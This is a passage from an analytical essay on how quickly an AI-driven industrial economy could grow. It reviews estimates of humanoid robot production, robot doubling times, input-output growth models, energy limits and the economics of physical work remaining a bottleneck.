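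They then check whether manufacturers could get the factories and parts. Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, although an existing car plant can switch products in six to ten months. The scarcest part is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb slowly, and each humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. This check gives lower numbers than the historical one.

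| Humanoids per year | What the number represents |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | Estimated production in 2025 |
| 500,000 | The most that current reducer output could support |
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable by the end of 2030 after the surge |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and factories open on time |
| Over 15 million | Possible only if things go unusually well |

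The study also estimates that the reducer supply could support 5 to 15 million humanoids a year after a surge in demand, but it does not forecast that this many will be built. More dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 motorised units in each hand, and if other companies copied this design, each robot could need three times as many reducers or more.

These estimates assume that humans manage the expansion, and they leave out robots building robots. Superintelligent AI might beat these estimates, especially by improving reducer production and redesigning robots around parts that are easy to get. More labour alone wouldn't help much. Denain and Rivière think factories making ten million humanoids a year would need only about 40,000 people to build them and up to 120,000 to run them.

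Recent news gives little sign that mass production of humanoid robots has started. In July 2026, Tesla didn't tell investors how many Optimus robots it had built on its new production line. According to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), the company said it was still installing the equipment and would start production soon. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Humanoid Robots to Experience Uptick in Demand in China, U.S. Markets* cites the market research firm Interact Analysis, which found that businesses weren't yet using humanoid workers on a large scale.

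Suppliers are waiting for orders before they expand, and low volumes keep prices from falling. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* lists force and touch sensors among the parts most likely to run short, because no other industry buys similar ones in bulk. AI pilots seem to need those parts most. A surge in demand would give suppliers a reason to expand, but they would start from a small base.

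Even so, 1.5 million robots, the low end of the 2030 range, could matter for AI. Building 100 gigawatts of data centres at once would take about 400,000 people, and a robot working around the clock at human speed could cover about four 40-hour-a-week jobs. For data centre construction, the robots' reliability may matter more than whether factories can make tens of millions of them.

### The self-driving precedent

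The history of self-driving cars suggests that robots may spread slowly even after they work. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. In 2015, a blind man rode alone in one of its cars on public roads in Austin, Texas. Waymo first opened a driverless service to the general public in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. By November 2025, it had about 2,500 cars, or roughly one in every 100,000 vehicles in the United States.

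Waymo was delayed because it had to prepare for rare events on public roads, expand city by city and satisfy regulators. Factory capacity wasn't the constraint, since carmakers already produced tens of millions of vehicles a year. Deploying a robot in a closed factory is easier, because the owner can keep people away and stop the machine when something looks wrong. Construction sites and emergency repairs are less predictable, and humanoid makers also have to build up a supply chain.

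Waymo also spent most of those years with much weaker AI than exists now. If poor judgement in unusual situations caused most of the delay, as Cotra believes, better AI should shorten the equivalent delay for robots. It would help less with proving that a machine is reliable, which takes many trials however good the software is.

Binder expects AGI to spread more like skilled workers joining a company than like cars or trains, because businesses could give it tasks as they would an employee. He calls a few years of delay a rounding error when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion happens at all. A few years matters much more for the timing of a takeoff, because a three-year wait for robots would be at least three times as long as a software explosion of three to twelve months.

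## How fast an automated industry could copy itself

Even when robots can do every job in a mine, a steelworks and a robot factory, there would still be very few of them, so the delay to a takeoff would also depend on how fast they could multiply. The usual measure is the robot doubling time, which is how long the stock of robots and other automated machinery takes to double. In a research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar report that the world's stock of robots last took six years to double. But people built those robots, and a machine that could do a factory worker's whole job would be in far greater demand.

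### Two quick estimates

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method starts from existing factories. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, and everything it makes goes into building more factories, it can copy itself in a year. If it adds only $500 million, it needs two years. The doubling time is therefore the value of the physical capital (buildings, machines and other equipment) divided by the value it adds each year.

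The estimate for American manufacturing in 2022 divides $5.4 billion of capital by $2.6 billion of value added to get about 2.1 years. Both amounts must be meant in trillions. $5.4 billion would buy only about 15 of ASML's EUV machines, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) puts all private plant and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion. The error doesn't affect the answer, because the ratio is the same.

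The formula is a little crude. New machines can start making more machines before the two years are up, which would shorten the doubling time to about 1.4 years (2.1 × ln 2). But if a tenth of the capital wore out each year, doubling would take about 1.8 years, so two years is a reasonable starting point.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, though very determined companies manage it faster. The figures also leave out labour, which is very roughly half the cost of making physical capital, but robots should cost less than people and can work all night. Their most important adjustment is a guess that AI could get two to four times as much out of the same equipment, which brings the doubling time down to "roughly 1 year or less". This guess rests on the same productivity gaps as their tenfold estimate for AI-directed human labour,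 and those gaps may exist simply because the best firms have better equipment.

Their other method estimates how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running day and night works three times as many hours, and they assume it gets twice as much done per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

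Five months is too short, as they point out, because the price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory, whose owner can spread the cost of the building and machines over perhaps ten years. If robots doubled every year, the factory would have to pay for itself in one year, and the charge would be ten times as high. Suppose the charge makes up a fifth of today's price, or $20,000. A robot with a payback time of T years would then cost $80,000 + $20,000 × 10/T and earn $240,000 × T in that time. Cost and earnings are equal when T is about 1.1 years, more than double the five-month estimate. Building factories in weeks instead of a year or two would also cost more.

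Davidson and Hadshar think these penalties stop mattering at a doubling time of about two years, and their estimate is one to two years. They then allow for a further halving, because AI could do the design and management work people are now paid to do, and again arrive at about a year or less.

However, their conclusions don't quite match. The main text puts the initial doubling time at around a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years", just after listing reasons to expect the shorter end of the range. Their arithmetic supports a year, but their historical examples fit the longer figure a bit better, since solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each took about two years to double when demand was high. Overall, their evidence seems to support one to two years.

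### Learning curves

If technology didn't improve, each doubling of the industry would take as long as the last. But manufacturers usually get better at making things as they make more of them. A learning curve describes how many times total production has to double before the cost halves. If a robot takes half as much machinery, material and labour to make, the same industry can make twice as many in the same time, so its doubling time halves.

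Nobody has trustworthy data on how many times robot production must double to halve the cost of a robot. The investment firm ARK Invest claims that one doubling is enough, but hasn't provided its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar therefore look at other industries. Computer hardware needed 1 to 2.5 doublings, chemicals 1 to 10, energy technologies 2 to 10, and the economy as a whole about 3. Computer chips were an exception at 0.2. Davidson and Hadshar think robots will need between 1 and 5.

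The difference is large. The table shows how long nine doublings, or about 500-fold growth, would take if the first doubling took a year.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|
| No learning | 9 years |
| 5 | 7 years |
| 3 | 5.3 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

With any learning, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time. Some physical limit would prevent that.

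Historical learning curves may also exaggerate the effect of experience. Solar panels got cheaper as companies made more of them, but decades of materials research also helped. An industry that doubled its output in one year would get only a year of outside research in that time, although plentiful AI researchers might make up for some of the difference. Davidson and Hadshar also note that if some other essential kind of equipment got cheaper more slowly than robots, it could hold back the rest of the industry.

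### Counting everything the machines need

Binder thinks a $30,000 humanoid could pay for itself in six weeks, but he doesn't conclude that industry would double that quickly. The robot would earn that money at today's wages, using equipment somebody else had already paid for. An industry that copies itself has to copy that equipment too, along with the mines, steelworks and power plants behind it.

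Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict, to within a couple of percentage points, how much steel the United States would need in 1950. Binder adds data on how much equipment each industry has and how quickly it wears out. From the tables and this data, he calculates the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces.

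A made-up economy with two industries shows how this works. One industry makes materials, the other makes machines, and both need machines to operate:

- Making $1 of materials a year uses up $0.20 of materials and takes $2 worth of machines.
- Making $1 of machines a year uses up $0.40 of materials and takes $1 worth of machines.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

The machine industry uses $40 billion of materials to make $100 billion of machines a year. The materials industry has to produce $50 billion of materials a year, because it uses $10 billion itself. At these output levels, each industry needs $100 billion of machines, so the total stock is $200 billion. Of the $100 billion of new machines, $20 billion replace worn-out ones and $80 billion expand the stock, which grows by 40% a year. If the economy splits the new machines evenly between the two industries, it can keep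 growing at that rate. With continuous compounding, it doubles every 1.7 years (ln 2 / 0.4).

With many industries, the same bookkeeping becomes a matrix equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. Ax is what the industries use up, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the extra equipment they need to grow at rate g. Only one value of g, the von Neumann growth rate, lets every industry have a positive output. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can sustain that rate.

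Binder calculated how fast automated production could copy itself for 398 American industries in 2017. He assumes that robots and AI can do every job, that companies have finished the research needed to make them, and that production methods otherwise stay the same. His results therefore apply only after the robotics delay and can't be used to estimate its length.

If robot labour were free, this economy would double every 14 months with factories keeping their present hours. Running them around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance, would cut this to 10 months, and running them without any stops would cut it to 6. Binder expects a robot economy to double in between 6 and 10 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also includes a check on 18 rich countries, including the United States, using coarser tables. The doubling times range from 1.0 year in France to 1.8 years in Germany, excluding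 Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are unreliable.

Once robots are good enough, building enough robots and computers adds only about a month at Binder's central prices. He assumes that a $30,000 robot working around the clock replaces four full-time workers, and that a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces 130. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing makes up just 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, while construction and machinery make up 37%, compared with about 6% today.

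A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would slow growth more than he suggests in his August 2026 essay. He claims the effect wouldn't be significant, but in his own calculation the doubling time rises from 15 to 25 months at present operating hours, or from 11 to 18 months around the clock. The economy would still grow extremely fast.

A tenfold increase is also plausible. If a robot worked at a tenth of human speed, that slowness alone would make robot labour ten times as expensive. Binder's central figures imply that the computing needed to replace one worker costs about 54 cents per working hour at cloud prices. Steering a robot with GPT-6 Astra would cost nearly $50 an hour, about 90 times as much. Smaller models trained for particular jobs should be far cheaper, and prices are falling quickly, but Binder's model describes an economy that has already brought this cost down.

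### What slows the copying

Construction delays hold back growth more when the economy is growing fast. If output doubles every ten months, the steel in a two-year factory project that is half finished could instead have gone into machines that more than doubled in number before the factory was complete. Binder assumes that robot crews working day and night could build a factory in three to six months. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Materials arrive throughout construction, so the average delay before they are put to use is about half the construction time. Even if buildings came into use two years after their materials went in, and equipment after six months, the economy would double about every 18 months.

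Ore quality declines as companies use up the best deposits. Copper ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today, and halving the concentration means digging and crushing twice as much rock for the same amount of copper. Below about 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock and takes vastly more energy to extract. But Binder finds that mining uses so little of the economy's equipment that declining ore quality barely reduces growth. Aluminium, which is abundant in the Earth's crust, can also replace copper in most electrical uses.

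Energy is a bigger problem. Building enough equipment for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. With factories running around the clock, a fully electrified economy would double every 17 months on nuclear power or 18 on solar power with four hours of battery storage, compared with 11 on fossil fuels. The solar figure is probably optimistic. A reader pointed out that four hours of storage isn't nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

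People will also want to consume some of the output. The table adds these effects one at a time and converts the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* into doubling times in months.

| Included in the calculation | Present hours | Around the clock | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
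| Plus construction delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Plus consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

The allowance for mining and energy looks too small. It doubles the equipment these industries need today, which is supposed to cover the switch away from fossil fuels. But the separate calculation for a fully electrified economy gives a doubling time of 17 or 18 months before any construction delays, compared with 12 in the table. The lower figure might suit the first doubling or two, while there is still oil to burn. After that, Binder's essay is a better guide, with a doubling time closer to two years than one at today's costs.

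Consumption has the largest effect and is the hardest to predict. The last row relies on a standard economic model of how much people save. In his essay, Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. He expects competition to keep reinvestment high. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested all its output and the other half, the first would have about twice the output of the second after two years.

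One reader of the series asked who would buy all these goods, given that today's factories ultimately serve human customers. Another replied that governments could put unlimited output into an arms race. That is possible, but the input-output tables can't show whether governments would choose to do it. Vasco Grilo made a similar point when he shared Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, on an online forum. He thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has revealed very little about how likely it is.

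### Starting from today's economy

All these doubling times describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which today's economy doesn't. Suppose the two-industry economy has the same $200 billion of machines, but $180 billion of them make materials and only $20 billion make machines. It can then produce only $20 billion of machines a year, just enough to replace the ones that wear out, so at first it can't grow. But if it puts every new machine into the machine industry, that industry will have $38 billion of machines a year later, and the total can start to grow. The United States is in a similar position, because machinery makes up 1% of its output now and would make up 17% in the fastest-growing mix.

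Binder begins with a simpler model of the transition. Investors put part of the existing economy's output into a separate, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Let Y be the existing economy's yearly output, f the share of it that they invest, g the growth rate of the automated sector, and v the value of the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output. The automated sector's capital K grows through its own reinvestment and through the money coming in:

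dK/dt = gK + fY

If K starts at zero and Y stays constant, then after t years

K = (fY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy, which takes capital of vY. Setting K equal to vY gives the time to double:

T = ln(1 + gv/f) / g

Suppose the growth rate is 0.6 a year, each dollar of yearly output requires $3 of capital, and investment is 13% of output, about what the United States now puts into buildings and equipment. Then gv/f is 13.8, and the economy doubles in a time T of ln(14.8)/0.6, or about 4.5 years. If investment is 130 times smaller, at 0.1% of output, the economy still doubles in about 12.5 years, because the sector grows mostly by copying itself. The growth rate matters more. Halving it to 0.3, with investment back at 13%, raises the doubling time to about 6.9 years.

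This model's weakness is that investors can't buy machine tools that nobody has made. Binder therefore built a second one with 71 industries, in which people keep consuming as much as they do now and an imaginary planner decides how much each industry produces and where new equipment goes. The planner's best strategy is to move quickly towards the fastest-growing mix of industries, almost regardless of what it ultimately wants to produce.

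Machinery and metals double within months in this model because they start small. Electricity and other utilities take the longest of the key industries to double, because they are already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of equipment. Since every industry uses energy, Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

In the fastest case, with factories running around the clock and no construction delays, this output doubles in 2.4 years and doubles again 1.4 years later. The first doubling takes 4.3 years at present operating hours, and four to five years with around-the-clock operation but realistic delays and savings. For example, with a half-year delay and half of output saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes 2.3. Even if people saved only 30% and new equipment took a year to come into use, electricity would double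 in less than seven years.

Saving more than about 70% doesn't help, because the machine industry can't expand fast enough to use the money. Scrapping houses and shops for parts saves a few months at most, because people need most of those buildings and few of the parts would be useful in a steelworks.

The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year, broadly in line with the range in Denain and Rivière's study of robot production. It reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year.

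The calculation assumes a planner who never makes a mistake, which is unrealistic. Doubling electricity output in four years requires 19% growth a year, and Dylan Patel says the United States struggled to get from no growth to 2%. The calculation also starts with mature automation, so it leaves out the time investors would need to notice the opportunity and robot crews would need to learn their work. But companies may already have shifted much of their production towards automation by the time such robots exist. Binder thinks these two effects would push in opposite directions but doesn't estimate either.

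The first doublings matter more to the brake argument than the steady rate that follows. An industry that eventually doubles every year might still take four years to double the power supply the first time, even after robots are good enough for every job.

### Advanced chips as the slowest part

One commenter on the series suspected there was a bottleneck that the tables don't show. Robots and AI need advanced chips, and doubling production of those chips every year might be much harder than doubling steel production. The commenter still expected fairly rapid industrial growth, but thought chips could limit each doubling, perhaps after a few rounds if not in the first.

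Binder answered that chips make up only a small share of the equipment the economy needs, even at pessimistic prices. He argued that long delays don't have to stop growth, because the economy can build a larger chip industry in advance. He admitted that he hadn't looked into this in detail and might have missed the problem, since advanced chips could be hidden inside a larger industry in the tables. He also accepted that growth could slow a lot if computing were a thousand times more expensive than he assumed, though he didn't expect prices to stay that high for long.

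The commenter wasn't convinced, and asked whether more spending could expand such a complicated industry quickly enough. A rough calculation shows why this is hard to settle. If a new fab takes four and a half years to build and perfect, an economy that doubles every 14 months will be about 14 times as large by the time the fab is ready, so chipmakers would have to plan for that larger economy when they start building. The economy could afford this, since chips are a small part of the total. But early on, more spending can't quickly produce more people who can polish Zeiss mirrors or more machines for making them.

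Binder's reply is therefore strongest for an automated economy that has been growing for years and has planned its fabs in advance. The objection applies most to the first few doublings, which start from today's chip industry. Its strength also depends on which chips the economy needs. Older kinds of chips might be much easier to mass-produce than those that require EUV, a possibility raised in another exchange in the comments. If robots can run on older chips, industry could keep growing while the supply of the best chips lags behind.

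### Better methods

The estimate so far assumes that robots replace people in factories that otherwise work as they did in 2017. Binder thinks this is too conservative, because companies designed those factories around expensive human workers. So he looked for faster methods that already exist or that companies have used in the past.

He is most confident about removing things that exist only for people, such as offices, payroll systems and the cabs on trucks. With construction delays included, removing them shortens the doubling time from about 12 months to 9 or 10. Better management could help too. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant in the top tenth gets about 50% more from its inputs than the average plant, though he assumes AI could close only about a third of the gap.

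Cheaper, less durable equipment also makes sense. A machine that lasts 30 years is a good buy today, but if the economy doubles every year, the machine will be a negligible part of it long before it wears out. Cheap labour also makes some old methods attractive again. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with expensive machinery, which raised output per worker but also increased the amount of equipment needed to make each product. By Binder's calculation, the von Neumann growth rate of American production methods has more than halved since 1947. If robots are cheap, a steel mill with fifty of them and simple equipment may be better than a highly mechanised mill with five.

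He estimates that combining existing methods would give a doubling time of four to eight months. The lower end is speculative because it requires picking the best methods from different decades for dozens of products, and nobody has tested whether robots could run a 1947 mill better than people did.

### Physical speed limits

More advanced technology might let industry copy itself much faster, and Binder uses energy to estimate a limit. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day needs ten days to replace the energy used to make it. An economy powered by such panels couldn't grow faster than 10% a day, even if the panels were all it had to build. Today's large solar installations take about a year to replace the energy used to make them, mainly because manufacturers build them to last for decades.

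With help from an AI model, he designed a system that needs to last only one year. Its panels are thin plastic films with two layers of perovskites, crystals that can absorb sunlight even when less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Robots would unroll the films on the ground and staple them down. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning rust into iron, would supply power at night. With a transmission line 1,000 kilometres long, the system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Once he includes the energy needed to build the factories and the time materials spend in production, the shortest possible doubling time for this design is about 16 days. Other versions range from about 9 to 23 days.

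This limit applies only to energy. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains, and Binder says their limits are harder to work out from basic physics. The design also relies on perovskite panels and battery materials that nobody has yet produced near this scale. The calculation shows that energy wouldn't prevent an advanced economy from doubling in weeks, but an actual economy might take much longer for other reasons.

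Some living things reproduce faster than that. Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that anything so simple could build the complicated machines an economy needs. Fruit flies are a better comparison because they have brains and respond to their surroundings in sophisticated ways, and their population can double in days in ideal conditions. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that flies may also be too weak and unintelligent to rebuild an industrial economy. Binder adds that the fastest-growing algae can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or move energy over long distances.

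Smaller machines might combine some of the speed of living things with the usefulness of industry. An engineer who read Binder's series estimated that a machine shop a fifth of the normal size could copy itself in about five weeks, because most industrial processes run faster at smaller scales. Ovens and electric motors are among the exceptions. Binder thinks very small machines that generated power where they used it, without long transmission lines, might be able to double their energy supply in several days.

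Davidson and Hadshar also try to estimate a maximum speed by extending the learning curve. They assume that robots could eventually use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At 100 watts each, about what a human body uses, that would power 100 trillion robots, a billion times the roughly 100,000 humanoids built by early 2025. If the doubling time starts at a year and falls by a factor of ten for every hundred-thousandfold increase in production, it ends up at a few days. If it falls that much for every thousandfold increase, it ends up at a few hours. Their most aggressive assumption gives less than a second, which is impossible for anything that has to move materials around. The slower results are consistent with how fast fruit flies multiply, but they depend on robots continuing to get easier to make at a steady rate through a billionfold increase in production.

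## How much growth is possible while physical tasks still need people

An industry can copy itself every year or two only if machines can do all of its work. Before robots can do this, there could be a period when AI does nearly all desk work and people still do most physical work. Many economists expect much less growth in that period than AI researchers do, because abundant thinking is of limited use when other inputs, such as physical labor, are scarce.

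### A ceiling on output

How much the scarcity of physical work matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can substitute one input for another. Suppose thinking becomes 10% cheaper compared with physical work. If the elasticity is 0.5, producers use about 5% more thinking for each unit of physical work. If it is zero, they always need the two in the same proportions, like left and right shoes.

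A standard production function turns this into numbers:

Y = [aC^r + (1 − a)P^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Y is output, C is cognitive input, P is physical input, a is the weight on cognitive input, and s is the elasticity. If C and P both start at 1, Y also starts at 1.

In this example, a = 0.6, P stays at 1 and AI increases C without limit. With s = 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1/(0.6/C + 0.4). The term 0.6/C shrinks towards zero, so output can never exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5 times its starting level. Most of the gain comes early, since ten times as much thinking raises output 2.2-fold. With s = 0.25, the ceiling is only about 1.36. With s = 1, the function becomes C^0.6 × P^0.4 and there is no ceiling.

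The ceiling is proportional to P, so doubling the amount of physical work done doubles the ceiling. The ceiling also rises steeply as s approaches 1, and is already 15.6 at s = 0.75.

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Kording and the labour economist Marinescu use a function of this kind to argue that the benefits of intelligence run out. An effector is their term for anything that acts on the physical world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. More intelligence makes effectors less wasteful, but it can't add anything once no waste is left. A smarter controller can speed up a car factory and reduce scrap, but only until the machines reach their mechanical limits.

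Physical work will probably remain the scarce input because its costs fall slowly. The price of getting AI to do a given task halves about every six months. The average price of an industrial robot halved roughly every 13 years between 1995 and 2025, falling from over $100,000 to about $20,000.

In one simulation, the amount of AI doubles every six months and AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years. Wages rise quickly and then level off. This result depends on an elasticity of 0.6 and a constant amount of physical equipment. Constant equipment is a fair approximation for a year or two, but over a longer period it leaves out the new factories and machines that would be built during a takeoff.

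### Evidence on the elasticity

Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that nobody has directly measured how easily intelligence can replace physical work. They take their value of 0.6 from studies of how easily American manufacturers replace workers with machines, reasoning that machines resemble physical input and workers resemble intelligence. The analogy is loose because factory workers also use their hands.

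In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) cite estimates of the elasticity between machines and labour that range from 0.3 to 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between individual tasks must be lower, because the published estimates include the effect of companies handing over whole tasks to machines, so they use 0.3. In the example with a = 0.6, elasticities of 0.3 and 0.7 give ceilings of 1.5 and 8.5, so the published range doesn't narrow down the ceiling much.

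Their best evidence that the elasticity is below 1 comes from computers. If it is below 1, computers should earn a shrinking share of income as computing power becomes more plentiful. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, while computing power has grown enormously. But for most of that time, computers were tools that needed a person to use them, so the past may be a poor guide to AI that can do a whole job.

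Kording and Marinescu also point to the small effects of early chatbots. Danish workers who used them saved about 3% of their time, and a survey of American adults in late 2024 found savings of 1.4% across the whole workforce. The savings may have been small because physical work was holding the economy back, or because the chatbots of 2024 weren't very good.

### Automating remote work alone

Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices extremely fast while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that large gains will not come until machines take over the vast majority of such links.

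Jones and Tonetti estimate how much AI could add to GDP without robots by supposing that it does everything a remote worker could do with a computer, with infinite productivity. They assume that this work now accounts for a third of GDP. At their preferred elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.3, GDP rises by less than 20%. At 0.5 it rises by half, and at 0.75 it more than triples. Automating only software, which makes up about 2% of GDP, would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5.

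The calculation leaves the rest of the economy unchanged, so the former remote workers produce nothing. The same formula can be applied to the case where they take the remaining jobs. Labour earns about two-thirds of GDP, so about a third still goes to human workers and about a third to the owners of machines. If the former remote workers are as productive as the people already in the remaining jobs, they double the labour available for that work.

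| Elasticity | GDP multiple if nothing else changes | If remote workers take the other jobs | If the number of machines also doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 6.8 |

At the lower elasticities, changes in the rest of the economy matter more than the automation. Even the largest gain would be small compared with an industrial explosion, but a threefold increase over ten years would mean growth of about 12% a year.

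Jones and Tonetti's forecasts do let workers move, and they include AI that speeds up research. If automation continues at its historical pace throughout the economy, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. If every industry improves like the computer industry, growth starts at about 4%, nearly reaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless people have to keep doing some essential tasks. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), mainly because the blogger expects automation sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. The post gives Jones and Tonetti's fastest forecast as 13% growth, probably from a later draft.

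These forecasts depend on an uncertain measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks machines did in each decade, and used the answers to work out how much faster machines improve than people. For American private business, they found a gap of at least 3.6 percentage points a year. If automation happened at half the speed ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap falls to 0.1. The weak-link logic would still hold, but historical data would be much less useful for predicting how soon machines will remove the weak links.

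### The one-task-in-twenty argument

Binder thinks a few tasks that only people can do would barely slow an industrial explosion. If people have to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, so production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers. He expects AI to have worked out how to automate the last tasks by then.

If machines take over the jobs of 95 out of 100 workers, all 100 people can do the work that machines can't do, which only 5 did before. Output can then grow twentyfold, even if every product needs the same mix of tasks as today.

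Jones and Tonetti's own formula is even more favourable to Binder. If people never stop doing tasks that account for 5% of costs, unlimited automation of the rest raises output by a factor of 20^(s/(1 − s)), which is 3.6 at an elasticity of 0.3. That figure assumes that the output of the human tasks stays constant. If people did every task at the start, moving them all to the remaining tasks multiplies output by another 20, for a total increase of about 72 times. So even pessimistic economic assumptions allow a twentyfold increase, provided that workers can move, there are enough machines and the human share of the work stays at one-twentieth.

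People can't move freely between jobs, which limits how much output can grow when AI frees them for physical work. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) compares the skills required in 306 American occupations and finds that people are less likely to switch to an occupation that needs very different skills. AI also tends to affect similar occupations at the same time, which leaves displaced workers with fewer similar jobs to move to. If AI freed 95 of every 100 workers and all of them could do the remaining work, output could grow about twentyfold. If only half of them could, it could grow about tenfold.

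The worst shortages also don't show up in the average. Almost anyone could carry parts around a building site, but few people can make the mirrors in ASML's machines. If growth depended on those mirrors, it would stop long before the economy ran out of workers.

In the example, machines would have to do the work of 1,900 people, or 19 times the entire original workforce. At the same ratio, an American workforce of about 170 million would need machines to do the work of 3.2 billion people. Even if software did half of that work and each robot covered four jobs by working around the clock, the country would need about 400 million robots. Binder's model of the transition does not reach hundreds of millions of robots until its eighth year.

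This shortage of machines helps his case. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek show that it makes sense to keep people on tasks machines could do until there is at least as much machinery per automated task as labour per human task. Until then, an extra machine is as useful as an extra worker, because it frees a person to do something only people can do. Human-only tasks would therefore not be the main limit at first, as long as the freed people could do them.

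A human share of one-twentieth is far too low for the beginning of a takeoff in which robots lag behind. Kording and Marinescu report that about 30% of American workers need to use their feet or legs at work, and that 44% work in manual occupations. If people still had to do all of that work, moving everyone into it would raise output only 3.3-fold or 2.3-fold, respectively, with the same mix of tasks. AI could raise these limits by directing workers so that each is more productive, but the tenfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect from this already includes a doubling of manual workers, so multiplying the limits by ten would count those workers twice.

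The limit rises quickly as robots improve. It is tenfold when people do a tenth of the work and a hundredfold when they do a hundredth. Most of the delay to growth would therefore come from robots that can't yet do common physical jobs, and much less from the last few tasks. The human share of the work could also go back up. Trammell and Korinek point out that technology has often created new human tasks, such as web development. If new tasks doubled the human share from 5% to 10%, the limit would fall from twentyfold to tenfold.

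### Redesigned work and faster research

Some tasks that seem to need people could disappear, because companies don't have to keep methods designed for human hands. Binder points out that AI agents already write code without typing on a keyboard. Similarly, a product made from snap-together parts might need no delicate wiring.

*Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies when it makes sense for AI to do several steps in a row. Its model includes the cost of coordinating people and machines, so it can be best to let AI do a step even if a person has the comparative advantage in it. For instance, it might not be worth stopping a production line so that a person who is slightly better at the fifth of ten steps can do it. Small improvements in AI can then have large effects, because automating one more step may connect two long chains of automated steps.

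In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb conclude that automating one task changes how much a company gains from automating the others, so the company may have to automate several at once. Automation could therefore be slow for a while even as robots steadily improve, then speed up once a whole process becomes worth automating. None of this research measures how quickly companies could redesign a fab or a power station, where testing a new method takes a long time.

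AI could also raise the ceiling by inventing equipment that lets the same number of people do more physical work. The long-run effect may be modest if ideas keep getting harder to find. Using one estimate of how quickly that happens, Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research alone would raise the long-run rate of technological progress from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grew by 1% a year, technology would improve by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

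A much faster burst could come first. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling roughly every ten months. They suggest that this burst could speed up the development of machines that do all the remaining work. The ceiling would then be temporary, and how long it lasted would depend partly on how much robotics research requires slow physical tests.

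### When machines can make more machines

Growth works differently once machines can do every task in production. In the simplest case that Trammell and Korinek consider, output is

Y = AK + BL

where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are how much each produces. People and machines can replace each other completely, so a fixed number of people no longer limits output. If output consists of more machines, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

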